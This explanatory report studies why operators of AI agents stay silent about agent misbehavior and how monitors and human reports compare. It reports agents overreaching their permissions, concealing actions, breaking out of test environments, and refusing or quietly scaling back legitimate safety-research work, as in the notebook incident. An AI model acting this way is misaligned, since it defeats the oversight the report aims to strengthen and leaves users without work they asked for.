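# Why frontline operators stay silent about AI agent misbehavior and how to change it

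## Who watches AI agents, and what counts as silence

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code, sending messages or changing records, with limited supervision. An operator is someone who starts an agent, approves its steps, watches it work or cleans up after it as part of an ordinary job. Operators are often the first to see misbehavior, meaning an action that goes against what the agent's user or organisation asked for or would permit. Researchers have studied for decades when employees pass on bad news and when they keep it to themselves, but mostly in workplaces without AI agents.

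*AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a list of incidents from Oso, a company that sells access-control software, describes a case at Meta. A software engineer used an internal agent to analyse a question on a company forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's explicit approval. A second employee followed the advice. For nearly two hours afterwards, engineers without authorisation could reach systems that held sensitive company and user data. Meta rated the event Sev 1, its second-highest severity level, and nobody confirmed any misuse of the data.

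Several people could have seen part of this. The engineer knew what the agent had permission to do, and so could recognise the post as a breach. The colleague saw an answer on a forum, perhaps with no sign that software had written it. The engineer later proposed clearer labels on AI-generated posts and a rule that agents must ask before acting on someone's behalf. Anyone who entered a system that should have been closed saw a permissions fault, but nothing to show that an agent was involved. The engineer could have told the team that maintains the agent, the colleague could have told the engineer, and the third person could have told security, but only the engineer's message would have been about an agent acting without permission.

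### Four kinds of operator

The engineer who supervises a coding agent has the best view of what it does, because this operator sets the task and can usually read the commands the agent ran and the changes it made. This matters because agents often hold permissions comparable to those of human employees, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. The paper adds that METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do on their own, knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of agents' actions. Some engineers do report what they see. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents* mentions interactions that OpenAI staff had reported through internal channels. The company's automated monitor, software that reads an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones, had also flagged all of these interactions.

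A support worker who takes over a failed customer chat arrives after the AI agent has already acted. In May 2024, the Chinese shopping site Taobao had workers watch an AI agent talk to customers and take over when an algorithm flagged a chat or when they saw for themselves that it was going wrong. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, a professor at Dartmouth, and co-authors studied the arrangement in a 17-day randomised experiment with 680,676 chats and 647 workers, of whom 302 supervised the agent alongside their ordinary chats and 345 worked without it. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* summarises the experiment. Workers could rescue chats that had failed for technical reasons, which took a little time, but they mostly could not rescue chats in which the customer was already frustrated. Their attention is on the customer, and while they are busy calming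 someone down they have little reason to ask whether the agent promised a refund it had no authority to give.

The office worker who approves an agent's transactions typically sees an amount, a payee, a line of explanation and a button, but not the steps that produced the request. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives unauthorised purchases as an example of what can happen when an attacker slips instructions into material that an agent reads. Such a purchase could look normal on an approval screen. An approval can also have consequences that the approver did not foresee. The AI Incident Database includes a case in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reportedly stored passwords and keys inside commands that users had approved for reuse. When people later published their settings files, they published these secrets too. Researchers reportedly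 found 31,088 of them in public code repositories, of which 5,343 still worked.

Contractors also review transcripts, the logs of what an agent received, wrote and did. AI News reported that about 1,000 conversations at OpenAI had set off moderate-severity alerts and gone to people for review, and that many of these came from the company's deliberate tests. A reviewer may see more detail than anyone else, but only after the fact and without knowing what the user really wanted. A contractor works for a different firm from the one that runs the agent, so a concern may have to pass through two sets of managers.

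Sometimes the first person to notice an AI agent misbehaving is an outsider who doesn't operate it. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI agents began writing to a public wiki on May 24, 2026. A wiki moderator noticed in June and started deleting the agents' edits. Visits from OpenAI's own network first appeared on June 21, and the editing stopped the next day, about four weeks after it began. An outsider like this has no manager to tell and may not know whose agent it is.

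### Misbehavior and ordinary error

In July 2026 Claude Opus 5, a model made by Anthropic, destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for the test environment. Backups restored only part of the data. The agent reported the loss itself, and a Russian news site took its headline from the agent's message, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026). The error was ordinary but damaging, and the same action would presumably have done no harm on the test copy.

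OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which staff told a model to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service. The model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions asked for results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and it posted them there. The loss was much smaller than in the database case, but the agent still went past a limit the user had set. OpenAI connected the episode with a broader pattern in which this model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

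The difference between an error and misbehavior is roughly whether the agent misunderstood the situation or crossed a limit that was in front of it, regardless of how much damage it did. METR similarly defines overreach as how far an agent "knowingly went" beyond its intended scope. An operator can rarely apply that test on the spot. The AI Incident Database also lists a report, dated September 2026, that Claude Code deleted about 48,000 live project files and their version history during a software repair. Someone looking at the empty folder cannot tell whether the agent misread a path or ignored a prohibition. Under a workplace rule of "report misbehavior, fix errors yourself", the operator therefore has to make the hardest judgment first, usually without the transcript. It seems wiser to ask operators to report any consequential action that nobody requested, and to let someone with the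 logs decide whether it was an error or misbehavior.

### What the public record contains

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogued 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave that number after the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Updates*, which lists the organisation's publications up to November 5, 2026, gives no newer total.

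Eighteen of the incidents came from METR's own tests of models that AI companies had shared with it. METR chose them from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, keeping the ones that looked most interesting in a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, with 21 from Anthropic's system cards (reports a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks) and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes that most of these 24 happened in real use. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously.

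In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. METR defines deception as taking steps to avoid detection or conceal an action. Five incidents involved steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase the logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of them if companies applied it. The severity scores call for some caution. METR sorted incidents into tiers by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop them, then had Claude Opus 4.7, which was the agent in seven of the 44, rank the incidents within each tier.

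METR also warns that it cannot rule out "much more severe incidents" that companies did not report or did not catch. This warning is especially important for understanding operators, because none of the 44 incidents came to METR directly from an operator at a company. If an engineer saw an agent overreach and said nothing, and no software flagged it, the company had nothing to publish or share. The catalogue is good evidence that agents do these things, but we can't use it to estimate how often, let alone how many people watched and kept quiet.

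The companies also had some control over what was published. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment behind the catalogue, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and could redact any of that information. METR disclosed these terms and said it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

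Larger counts exist, but they cover more loosely defined events. OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. Nobody has verified the complaints, a language model sorted them, and some of the categories, such as flattery, fall outside this report's definition of misbehavior. About 79 percent of the complaints were rated as involving negligible or minor harm, and 121 as involving severe harm. The collection does show that people who use agents notice a good deal and are willing to write it down, but they did so in public posts that the person able to act on them may never see.

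Public posts have another weakness. Ezell and colleagues point out that reporting systems built on public data leave out the material an investigator most needs, such as the agent's written reasoning or browser history, because it may be sensitive. Often only the organisation that ran the agent has those records, and it can match them to a report that starts internally.

### Voice, silence and psychological safety

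Voice means choosing to raise a problem or an idea with someone who has the power to act on it. Answering an auditor's direct question does not count, since the speaker has little choice, and neither does complaining to a colleague who can do nothing about it. Silence means knowingly holding back a concern that could matter to the organisation, so an operator who never noticed the agent's action is not silent in this sense. That operator needs a better screen or more time, while one who saw the problem and said nothing needs a reason to speak.

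Silence often looks like competence. An engineer finds that the agent has changed a file it should not have touched, restores the file, rewrites the instruction in firmer terms and carries on. This is a workaround, a local fix that gets the task done but leaves the cause unreported. The next team to use the agent will run into the same problem.

An operator can also speak up to one organisation and stay silent towards another. Usually both the developer, which builds the AI model, and the deployer, which puts it to work, can act on an agent's misbehavior. A user who complains on a coding tool's GitHub page may well reach the developer while the employer, whose files the agent deleted, hears nothing.

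Whistleblowing here means telling an outsider, such as a regulator, a journalist or a legislator, about wrongdoing. It carries different risks from telling a manager, and a separate body of law governs it. In a September 2026 letter to OpenAI, carried by Capitol Releases, a US senator quoted an employee's remark to *Time* magazine that, internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while". The remark suggests that knowledge of such incidents had spread inside the company before the public heard of them, but it does not show whether that employee, or anyone else, had first raised the matter at work. Most of what operators see is far from a scandal, and what matters is whether the right colleague hears about it within days.

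Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that speaking up will not bring punishment or humiliation. Because it describes the team rather than the individual, even a bold person can work in an unsafe team. It is separate from futility, the belief that speaking up will change nothing. An operator may be confident that the boss will receive a report kindly and then forget it. Lu found a similar reaction among Taobao's workers, who put less effort into chats with angry customers because they knew how rarely such chats could be turned around. Psychologists call this learned helplessness. Lu's finding concerns effort with customers rather than candour with managers, but the habit could plausibly spread.

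### Five links

A warning helps only if an operator notices something, decides to mention it, and gets it past people of higher rank to someone who understands what it means, and if it then leads to a change. It can fail at any of these steps, and the failures look alike from outside.

Misbehavior can go unnoticed for months. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it labelled "critical" until months after they happened. An operator who does notice something then decides privately whether to speak up, weighing the trouble it would cause and the chance that nothing was wrong. Rank matters because of the authority gradient, the difference in standing that makes a junior person reluctant to challenge a senior one. The gradient is steep for a contractor who doubts an agent that the client's executives are proud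 of.

A warning can get past all of that and still go to the wrong people. OpenAI said that it had historically "treated misalignment largely as a research question", to be written up in publications such as system cards, SiliconANGLE reported. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing something other than what people intended. A company that treats such behavior as a research question may record it accurately but never respond to it as an emergency. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began to introduce a new internal process for reporting safety issues in September 2026, as it disclosed six more incidents.

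The last link is the change itself, which can range from repairing a server to changing how people work with an agent. OpenAI made both kinds of change in 2026. By July 4, agents under test had caused an outage on an internal server. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, its security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed. In the case of the long-running model that posted to GitHub, OpenAI paused access to the model, built new evaluations from the failures it had seen, added monitoring and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access.

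Some arithmetic shows why the links need attention together. The chance that a problem leads to a change is a product:

P(change) = P(notice) × P(speak, given notice) × P(past rank, given speaking) × P(heard, given past rank) × P(change, given heard)

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five factors is 0.8, a level most managers would probably be happy with. Their product is about 0.33, so about two in three problems produce no result. Raising one factor to 1 increases the product only to 0.41. The factors also affect each other over time. An operator whose last three reports got no response is less likely to write a fourth, so a failure to respond to reports later shows up as silence from operators.

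## What operators notice and what they miss

Operators can report only what they have seen. A lack of reports about an agent may mean that nothing went wrong, that operators saw a problem and didn't report it, or that nobody saw the problem. Managers can't tell which by counting reports.

In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic identified the incident only in August, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had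 broken out of a test environment. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed the transcripts that contained the January one. Staff found those while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass picked out, and found no other case as serious as these four.

This looks like a failure to notice rather than a case of silence. A company running that many tests can't have a person read each one as it happens, so there may have been no operator watching who could have spoken up.

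Even with someone at the screen, the agent's action has to show up where the operator can see it, the operator has to look, and the operator has to recognise that the agent should not have done it:

P(notice) = P(visible) × P(look, given visible) × P(recognise, given look)

An office worker whose approval screen shows only an amount and a payee cannot see the steps the agent took. The colleague at Meta who followed advice from a forum post may not have recognized that an agent had written it. Operators also tend to check agents' work less as agents become more reliable.

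### Approval fatigue

An operator of a good coding agent is exposed to both automation complacency and approval fatigue. Automation complacency is the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to check it less and less closely. Approval fatigue is a related habit of clicking "yes" on permission prompts without reading them, after hundreds have turned out to be harmless. Complacency comes from trust in the machine, so it can affect even someone who never sees a prompt.

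An operator can fall into either habit without being lazy. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times in a working day and the operator ought to refuse one request in 10,000. A bad request arrives about once every 50 working days. If each request takes 20 seconds to read properly, reading them all takes over an hour a day, or about 55 hours for each bad request. An operator who skims saves that hour, and on 49 days out of 50 nothing bad happens as a result. One who reads a random tenth of the requests will come across a bad one about every two years.

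Operators also get poor feedback from experience. When they approve something harmful, the harm may appear much later or in another team's files, so they may never connect it with their approval. Instead, they learn that reading what they approve is a waste of time.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 describes this pattern among the company's own staff. Before running a command that is not on the user's list of allowed ones, Claude Code usually displays it and waits for approval. Anthropic judged this review to be weak and thought the likely reason was that the overwhelming majority of reviews turn up nothing malicious, which leads to "a low level of user caution". Most users also auto-approved code changes and simple commands, such as those that run tests, so the agent went ahead without asking. Employees still often skimmed or read what the agent wrote.

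This admission is easier to believe because Anthropic had little to gain from it. Its staff probably know more than most people about how an agent can go wrong, so there is no obvious reason to expect operators at an insurance company or a hospital to read more closely. However, "a majority" could mean 51 percent or 95 percent, and the explanation is Anthropic's best guess, not an experimental result.

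Auto-approval can be sensible, since an engineer who lets the agent run tests freely may have more attention left for a command that touches customer data. But the engineer gives up the chance to notice a problem as it happens and has to rely on a later check. At Anthropic, people review the large majority of the nontrivial code used directly to develop models or run infrastructure before it enters the shared codebases, but they review only some research code. A later check can stop a bad change from spreading, but it can't restore a file that the agent has already deleted.

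Some agents now work with hardly any approval prompts. Anthropic wrote that its staff increasingly let coding agents work autonomously, and that small prototypes occasionally ran from employees' own development environments without further supervision, though usually with restricted permissions. In these cases, operators mostly see the result. Approval fatigue isn't the problem, because they aren't being asked to approve anything.

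### What staff do report

Anthropic says its employees routinely report surprising or concerning AI behavior, either with the thumbs-down button in its chat application or in Slack channels set up for feedback. Both methods are quick, and employees don't have to decide first whether the behavior was an error or something worse.

Anthropic usually gives a new model several days or weeks of internal use before it becomes a widely used default, and employees are especially inclined to report problems in the first few days. People may watch an unfamiliar tool closely and relax once it has behaved well for a while. Or they may see no point in repeating the obvious quirks that colleagues have already reported by the second week. Either way, reports decline just as the model takes on more of the work, so a drop in complaints in the third week is weak evidence that the model has improved.

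Reports also skew towards behavior whose effects people notice. Anthropic relies to some extent on people outside the company, who send complaints through the same kind of button, by email or on social media. Even where it has no direct monitoring, it expects to hear about "a significant fraction of highly-consequential incidents" from the users they affect. That expectation is reasonable when an agent wipes a database, but less so when an agent reads files it should not have read and changes nothing.

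An incident inside Anthropic illustrates the difference. An employee whose use of AI the company did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents, on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, those agents ran without permission prompts or monitoring. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the company's disclosures, people noticed when an agent deleted a number of other jobs, apparently by accident, and they then shut it down. The engineering essay *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* adds that the team could not establish exactly what the agent had been trying to do because logs were missing. If the agent had not deleted those jobs, probably no one would have looked into what it was doing.

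Heavy use by staff can also fail to reveal behavior that isn't especially well hidden. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes refused to help with certain safety research tasks for dubious reasons. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not identified this itself, and added that the refusals were rare in ordinary use and easy to get around. That may be why nobody had paid them much attention, since an engineer can rephrase the request after an odd refusal and be back at work within a minute.

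### Work credited to an AI "employee"

How closely people check work also depends on who they think produced it. A team that included Matthew Kropp of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, tested this with 1,261 managers, directors and executives. They worked in HR and finance in the United States, Canada and the European Union, according to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE). Each participant had 20 minutes to review five documents with errors built in, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. The documents were identical except for the stated author, which was an AI tool, an AI employee named ALEX-3 that reported to the participant, or a human employee.

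Managers identified 18 percent fewer errors when the AI was labeled an employee, according to BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026). With that label, people also assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for errors to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

The team's July 2026 paper reports a slightly smaller drop of 16 percent compared with the "AI tool" label. That figure is for managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisation charts. They made up about 23 percent of the managers, or some 290 people, which leaves fewer than 100 for each label if the groups were even. This is much less evidence than a sample of more than 1,200 suggests. Still, participants got their labels at random and the documents were the same, so the quality of the work can't easily explain the gap.

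In the same group, requests for someone else to review the document rose by 44 percent. These managers had found fewer of the errors themselves, and although asking for a second opinion is sometimes a sign of caution, Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reported that Kropp described the behavior as "people sort of passing the buck". A second reviewer who assumes that the first one read the document carefully may skim it too, so the organisation could end up with two approvals from people who had read very little of it.

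The experiment's results are probably too optimistic for operators' ordinary work. The managers knew that their task was to review, and every document contained something to find, but operators who approve an agent's actions between other jobs rarely find anything. The managers were also checking finished documents rather than watching an agent act, and nobody has shown that the label would have the same effect on someone reading a list of commands.

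Companies can easily avoid this particular loss by describing the software as software. Rogelberg reports that participants who received the "employee" label were no more inclined to adopt AI than the others, so the label did not seem to bring the benefit managers hoped for.

### The notebook nobody opened

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers events up to July 15, describes a case in which agents left a plain record of what they were doing and the people in charge did not read it for three days. In a safety experiment, several Claude agents were looking for new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned, so that researchers could study the problem. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to an automated scoring system. Researchers followed the work mainly through the scores, the datasets and summaries, and seldom dealt with the agents directly.

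*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes an agent that became concerned about its task. In its written reasoning, the agent accepted that the task was legitimate research in a controlled setting, but it decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones. It recorded this decision in the shared notebook, and other agents read the note and did the same. The scores continued to look normal. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found that the partial refusal had spread to several agents.

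The scores did measure the quality of the datasets the agents submitted. They could not show that the agents had given up on half of the assignment, because polished versions of old techniques can score well. A person noticed the problem from a sense of how fast the work should have been going. That sense is hard to build into a scoring system, and a researcher who has only seen the scores may not develop it.

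How badly the agents behaved is debatable. thezvi argues that an AI system might reasonably hesitate over a request to invent ways of corrupting models, and sees the episode as more a failure of process, perhaps combined with a lack of trust, than a failure of alignment. In this view, the agents should have been free to refuse and should have done so openly. It was still misbehavior by the definition used here, since the agents held back effort that the organisation had asked for. But they wrote their decision down where any researcher could have found it, so the three-day delay reflects how people were watching at least as much as how the agents behaved.

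Three days was also rather quick compared with another failure disclosed in the same report. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, was meant to detect dangerous requests about biology but had not been running on one stream of conversations. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes this as an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed. It affected around 133 million conversations that roughly 50,000 contractors held with models to give feedback. When Anthropic later scanned the stored conversations and checked 62 of them by hand, it found no misuse that had given anyone practical help. The contractors could hardly have reported the fault, because a conversation that a working classifier has passed as safe looks exactly like one that no classifier has examined.

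This is another kind of complacency, in which people trust an alarm because it has been quiet. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends occasionally feeding in a known bad example to check that the alarm still goes off. It also suggests that people open a few raw outputs at random instead of relying on the examples in the model's own summary. Reading outputs at random for a few minutes a day would probably have led someone to the notebook sooner.

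Planting known bad examples could work on human reviewers too. In the earlier illustration, with 200 requests a day, one planted request in every 1,000 would give the operator something to find each week instead of every ten weeks. That might be often enough to keep them reading carefully. The organisation would also learn how many of the planted requests its operators catch, which is otherwise very hard to find out. Some operators would resent the test, especially if managers used the results to discipline people, and that resentment is unlikely to make them speak up more.

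### Comparing a monitor with employees' reports

Automated monitors are an obvious answer to approval fatigue because they do not tire. OpenAI's monitor flagged everything that employees had reported and also identified incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, according to IT Brief UK. When OpenAI published this comparison in March 2026, the monitor had been running for five months and had covered tens of millions of coding trajectories, each the record of one agent's work on a task. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

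About 1,000 conversations out of tens of millions of trajectories set off moderate alerts, or fewer than one in 10,000. Someone reading trajectories at random could go months without finding one, so software has a clear advantage in this kind of search.

The comparison covers three of the four possible combinations:

| | Monitor flagged it | Monitor did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **An employee reported it** | Every reported case | No cases |
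| **No employee reported it** | Some additional cases | Unknown |

The top row is evidence that the monitor works, and the evidence is stronger when there are more reports. A monitor that misses one in four of the problems employees report would still catch all of them about 6 percent of the time if there were only ten reports (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056). With a hundred reports, it would almost never catch them all.

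Employees' reports are also an easy test for a monitor. People mostly report what struck them as strange, and a monitor is likely to flag an action strange enough for a busy engineer to notice. Success on those cases is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch behavior that looked normal to everyone.

The bottom right cell holds the problems that no employee reported and the monitor did not flag, so the comparison could not count them. OpenAI's result therefore can't show that the monitor catches everything. It also can't show that employees' reports are unnecessary, because the reports that would prove their worth were never made. The number of problems in that cell can be estimated, but only with more information than these two lists provide.

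Tests with planted misbehavior avoid this difficulty because the researchers know how many cases there are to find. When Anthropic tested its own monitor on 187 simulated transcripts of subtle attacks, the monitor caught 91 percent and missed about 17. We can't infer from this what OpenAI's monitor would miss, since the test used a different company's monitor and artificial scenarios. But the result shows that a monitor can perform well and still leave cases for people to find.

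Someone has to read a monitor's alerts, and that person must sort through many harmless cases, just as the operators did. In February 2026 Anthropic's monitor ran on at least 10 percent of code edits and commands for more than 90 percent of employees, and produced around 10,000 alerts a week. Other software removed common false alarms and summarised the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, roughly one for every 500 alerts.

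The cases that OpenAI's monitor flagged and no employee reported are perhaps the most useful for understanding operators. In each case, someone had started the agent or was using its work. Some of these people had probably auto-approved the action and never saw it. Others may have seen it, fixed the damage and moved on. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these groups, but a company could roughly separate them by asking a sample of the operators soon afterwards whether they had noticed anything. The answers would not be fully reliable, since someone who had kept quiet might feel safer denying having seen it. But if many operators said they had noticed, the company would know that better screens alone would not help.

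## How a person decides whether to speak up

An operator who notices an agent behaving oddly still has to decide whether to mention it. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that other employees usually influence this decision. They used the term organisational silence for the widespread withholding of information about problems, and traced it partly to beliefs that employees share. Employees talk to each other, watch what happens to colleagues who complain, and come to agree that speaking up is dangerous, pointless or both. Morrison and Milliken expected more silence in centralised organisations and in those whose managers differ demographically from their staff.

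Later evidence fits part of their proposed theory. Morrison, Wheeler-Smith and Kamdar studied 42 groups of engineers at a large chemical company and found that a group's shared beliefs about speaking up strongly predicted how much its members did so. Supervisors may hold discouraging beliefs too. *Sounds of Silence*, an article from New York University's Stern School of Business, cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. Supervisors who doubt that their own bosses welcome candour have little reason to invite it from their staff.

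### Forty interviews

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) asked 40 full-time employees whether they had ever felt unable to raise a concern with someone above them. The employees, recruited through part-time MBA classes at a large city university, worked in fields such as finance, consulting and advertising. Thirty-four of them (85 percent) had kept quiet at least once about something they considered important. About half said they generally felt comfortable speaking up, so at least a third of the sample must have kept quiet about an important concern despite that general comfort.

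Most people gave more than one reason for their silence:

| Reason | Share of the sample | People |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% | 13 |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% | 12 |
| A hierarchical or unsupportive organisation | 30% | 12 |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% | 11 |
| Futility | 25% | 10 |
| Fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% | 9 |
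| Worry about harming someone else | 20% | 8 |
| A distant or unsupportive supervisor | 20% | 8 |

The interviews show that people worry about much more than losing their jobs, though the order of the reasons means little because only a few people separate one row from the next. Milliken and colleagues suggested how being labeled a "troublemaker" could do lasting damage. Coworkers stop trusting the person, leave them out of discussions and cooperate less. The person's work then suffers, and so do their chances of promotion. This can happen without any manager deciding to retaliate, so a company rule against retaliation would do little to prevent it.

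The topic people most often felt unable to raise was the competence of a colleague or boss, at 37.5 percent of the sample. Problems with how the organisation worked came next, at 35 percent. A report about an AI agent can involve both, especially if a colleague set the agent up or a manager chose it.

Of the 34 people who had stayed silent, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't speak up," said an employee of an internet consulting firm. Someone at an electronics company said colleagues were all frustrated with a faulty part of a system, but nobody in Texas responded. People can stay quiet because they know that others are aware of a problem, which researchers call the voice bystander effect.

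The 85 percent is a poor estimate for workers in general, because the sample was small and fairly young, and people who signed up for a study about speaking to superiors may have been unusually likely to have a story to tell. Milliken and colleagues thought their interviewees, if anything, under-reported silence, because MBA students like to see themselves as people who speak up.

### Fear and futility

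People may stay quiet more often because they think speaking up is futile than because they are afraid. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* (2015) quotes researchers who compared the two reasons. In the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, 26 percent of respondents said they withheld problems or ideas because speaking up felt futile, and 20 percent because they feared personal consequences. In a large multinational corporation, futility was 1.8 times as common as fear as a reason for keeping ideas from a direct supervisor.

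Futility also ranked first in a BusinessDay article based on 439 full-time employees in the Cornell survey. If the percentages above describe the same 439 people, about 114 cited futility and 88 cited fear. This lead is modest and depends partly on how researchers count. Milliken and colleagues divided fear into several categories. If they had combined the fears of being labeled, damaging relationships and facing retaliation, at least 12 people would have been counted as citing fear, compared with 10 who cited futility.

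People may also find it easier to tell an interviewer that complaining is pointless than to admit they are afraid. Still, a sense of futility seems to be a common reason for silence, so a promise not to punish anyone is unlikely to be enough to get people to speak up.

### Unwritten rules

Some people keep quiet even though no one has suffered for speaking up in their current job. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) suggests that this is because they hold implicit voice theories, which are beliefs they rarely question about the situations in which it is dangerous or improper to raise something with a superior. In interviews at a large corporation, such beliefs seemed to explain why people were reluctant to offer even suggestions that would help the company. Detert and Edmondson then ran a survey to see how widely the beliefs applied.

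The website Agility Visual lists five of these beliefs. Each could easily stop a report about an AI agent:

| Belief | An operator who might stay silent because of it |
|---|---|
| People who helped create a process take criticism of it personally | One whose colleague wrote the agent's instructions |
| Speaking up requires solid data or a solution | One who saw a single odd action and has no logs |
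| Raising a problem in front of the boss's superiors makes the boss look bad | One whose manager is showing the agent to directors |
| It is wrong to embarrass the boss in front of the group | One who sees the problem during a team meeting |
| Speaking up is bad for a career | One who hopes for a promotion this year |

The belief that people need solid data before speaking up is a particular problem for operators, because they often don't have the agent's transcript. An operator who waits for proof may be waiting for evidence that only the people receiving the report could find.

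These beliefs can keep people quiet without making them feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place." Someone who doesn't interrupt a meeting to correct the boss may see their silence as good manners.

*Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012) describes implicit voice theories as beliefs that employees internalise from dealing with authority over time. A new employee may therefore stay silent under an approachable manager because of what an earlier boss did. The new manager would struggle to see why, since nothing in the current team explains it.

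### Fifty-one teams at a furniture company

Beliefs about speaking up can also differ between teams with the same employer. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) recalled two nurses on different teams at one hospital. One said that mistakes were serious because the drugs were so toxic, so nobody was ever afraid to tell the nurse manager. The other said, "You get put on trial!"

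The 1999 study measured such differences at an office-furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams, including sales, production, management and product development teams. To measure psychological safety, she asked how far members agreed with statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team." Other questions covered learning behavior, such as seeking feedback, asking for help and talking about errors. Managers outside each team who received its work also rated its learning and performance.

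Members of the same team tended to agree about how psychologically safe their team was, which supports treating safety as a property of the team. Safer teams also reported more learning behavior, with a correlation of 0.80. Psychological safety alone accounted for 63 percent of the differences between teams in self-reported learning, and 35 percent when the outside managers rated the learning instead.

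Some of that drop probably reflects a weakness of surveys. People who like their team may give it high marks for everything, which makes the things they rate look more closely related than they are. The managers also saw less of what happened inside each team, so their ratings may have missed real learning. Still, 35 percent is a strong relationship for research of this kind.

Edmondson also measured team efficacy, the belief that a team can accomplish what it sets out to do. She reasoned that people will reveal an error if they expect no rejection and think the team can use the information. Once she controlled for psychological safety, efficacy added almost nothing to predictions of members' own learning ratings, but it did help predict the managers' ratings. The evidence that both beliefs matter was therefore mixed. Efficacy is also only a rough opposite of futility, since a very capable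 team can still ignore its most junior member.

Edmondson surveyed the teams only once, so the results don't show whether people discuss errors because they feel safe or come to feel safe after discussing errors without getting into trouble. The questions were also about everyday learning rather than serious misconduct.

### The decision as an inequality

Milliken and colleagues compared the decision to a calculation of subjective expected utility, in which people weigh each outcome by how likely they think it is. Morrison's *Employee Voice and Silence* (2014), a review of the research, similarly describes two judgments: whether speaking up will work and whether it is safe. A simple version is that an operator speaks up if

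p × B > q × C + e

Here p is the chance that someone acts on the report, and B is the value the operator places on preventing the harm. On the other side, q is the chance of a penalty, C is how bad the penalty would be for the operator, and e is the effort of reporting. Penalties can range from a lost job to a reputation for complaining.

Suppose that p = 0.1, B = 100, q = 0.05, C = 300 and e = 2. These numbers are only illustrative. C is larger than B because the operator would suffer the whole penalty, while most of the harm from the agent would fall on the company or its customers. Speaking up then has an expected benefit of 10 and an expected cost of 17, so the operator stays silent. Some changes tip the decision and others don't:

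| Change | p × B | q × C + e | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 17 | Silent |
| Double p to 0.2 | 20 | 17 | Speaks |
| Halve q to 0.025 | 10 | 9.5 | Speaks, barely |
| Cut e to 0 | 10 | 15 | Silent |
| Cut q to 0, but p is only 0.01 | 1 | 2 | Silent |

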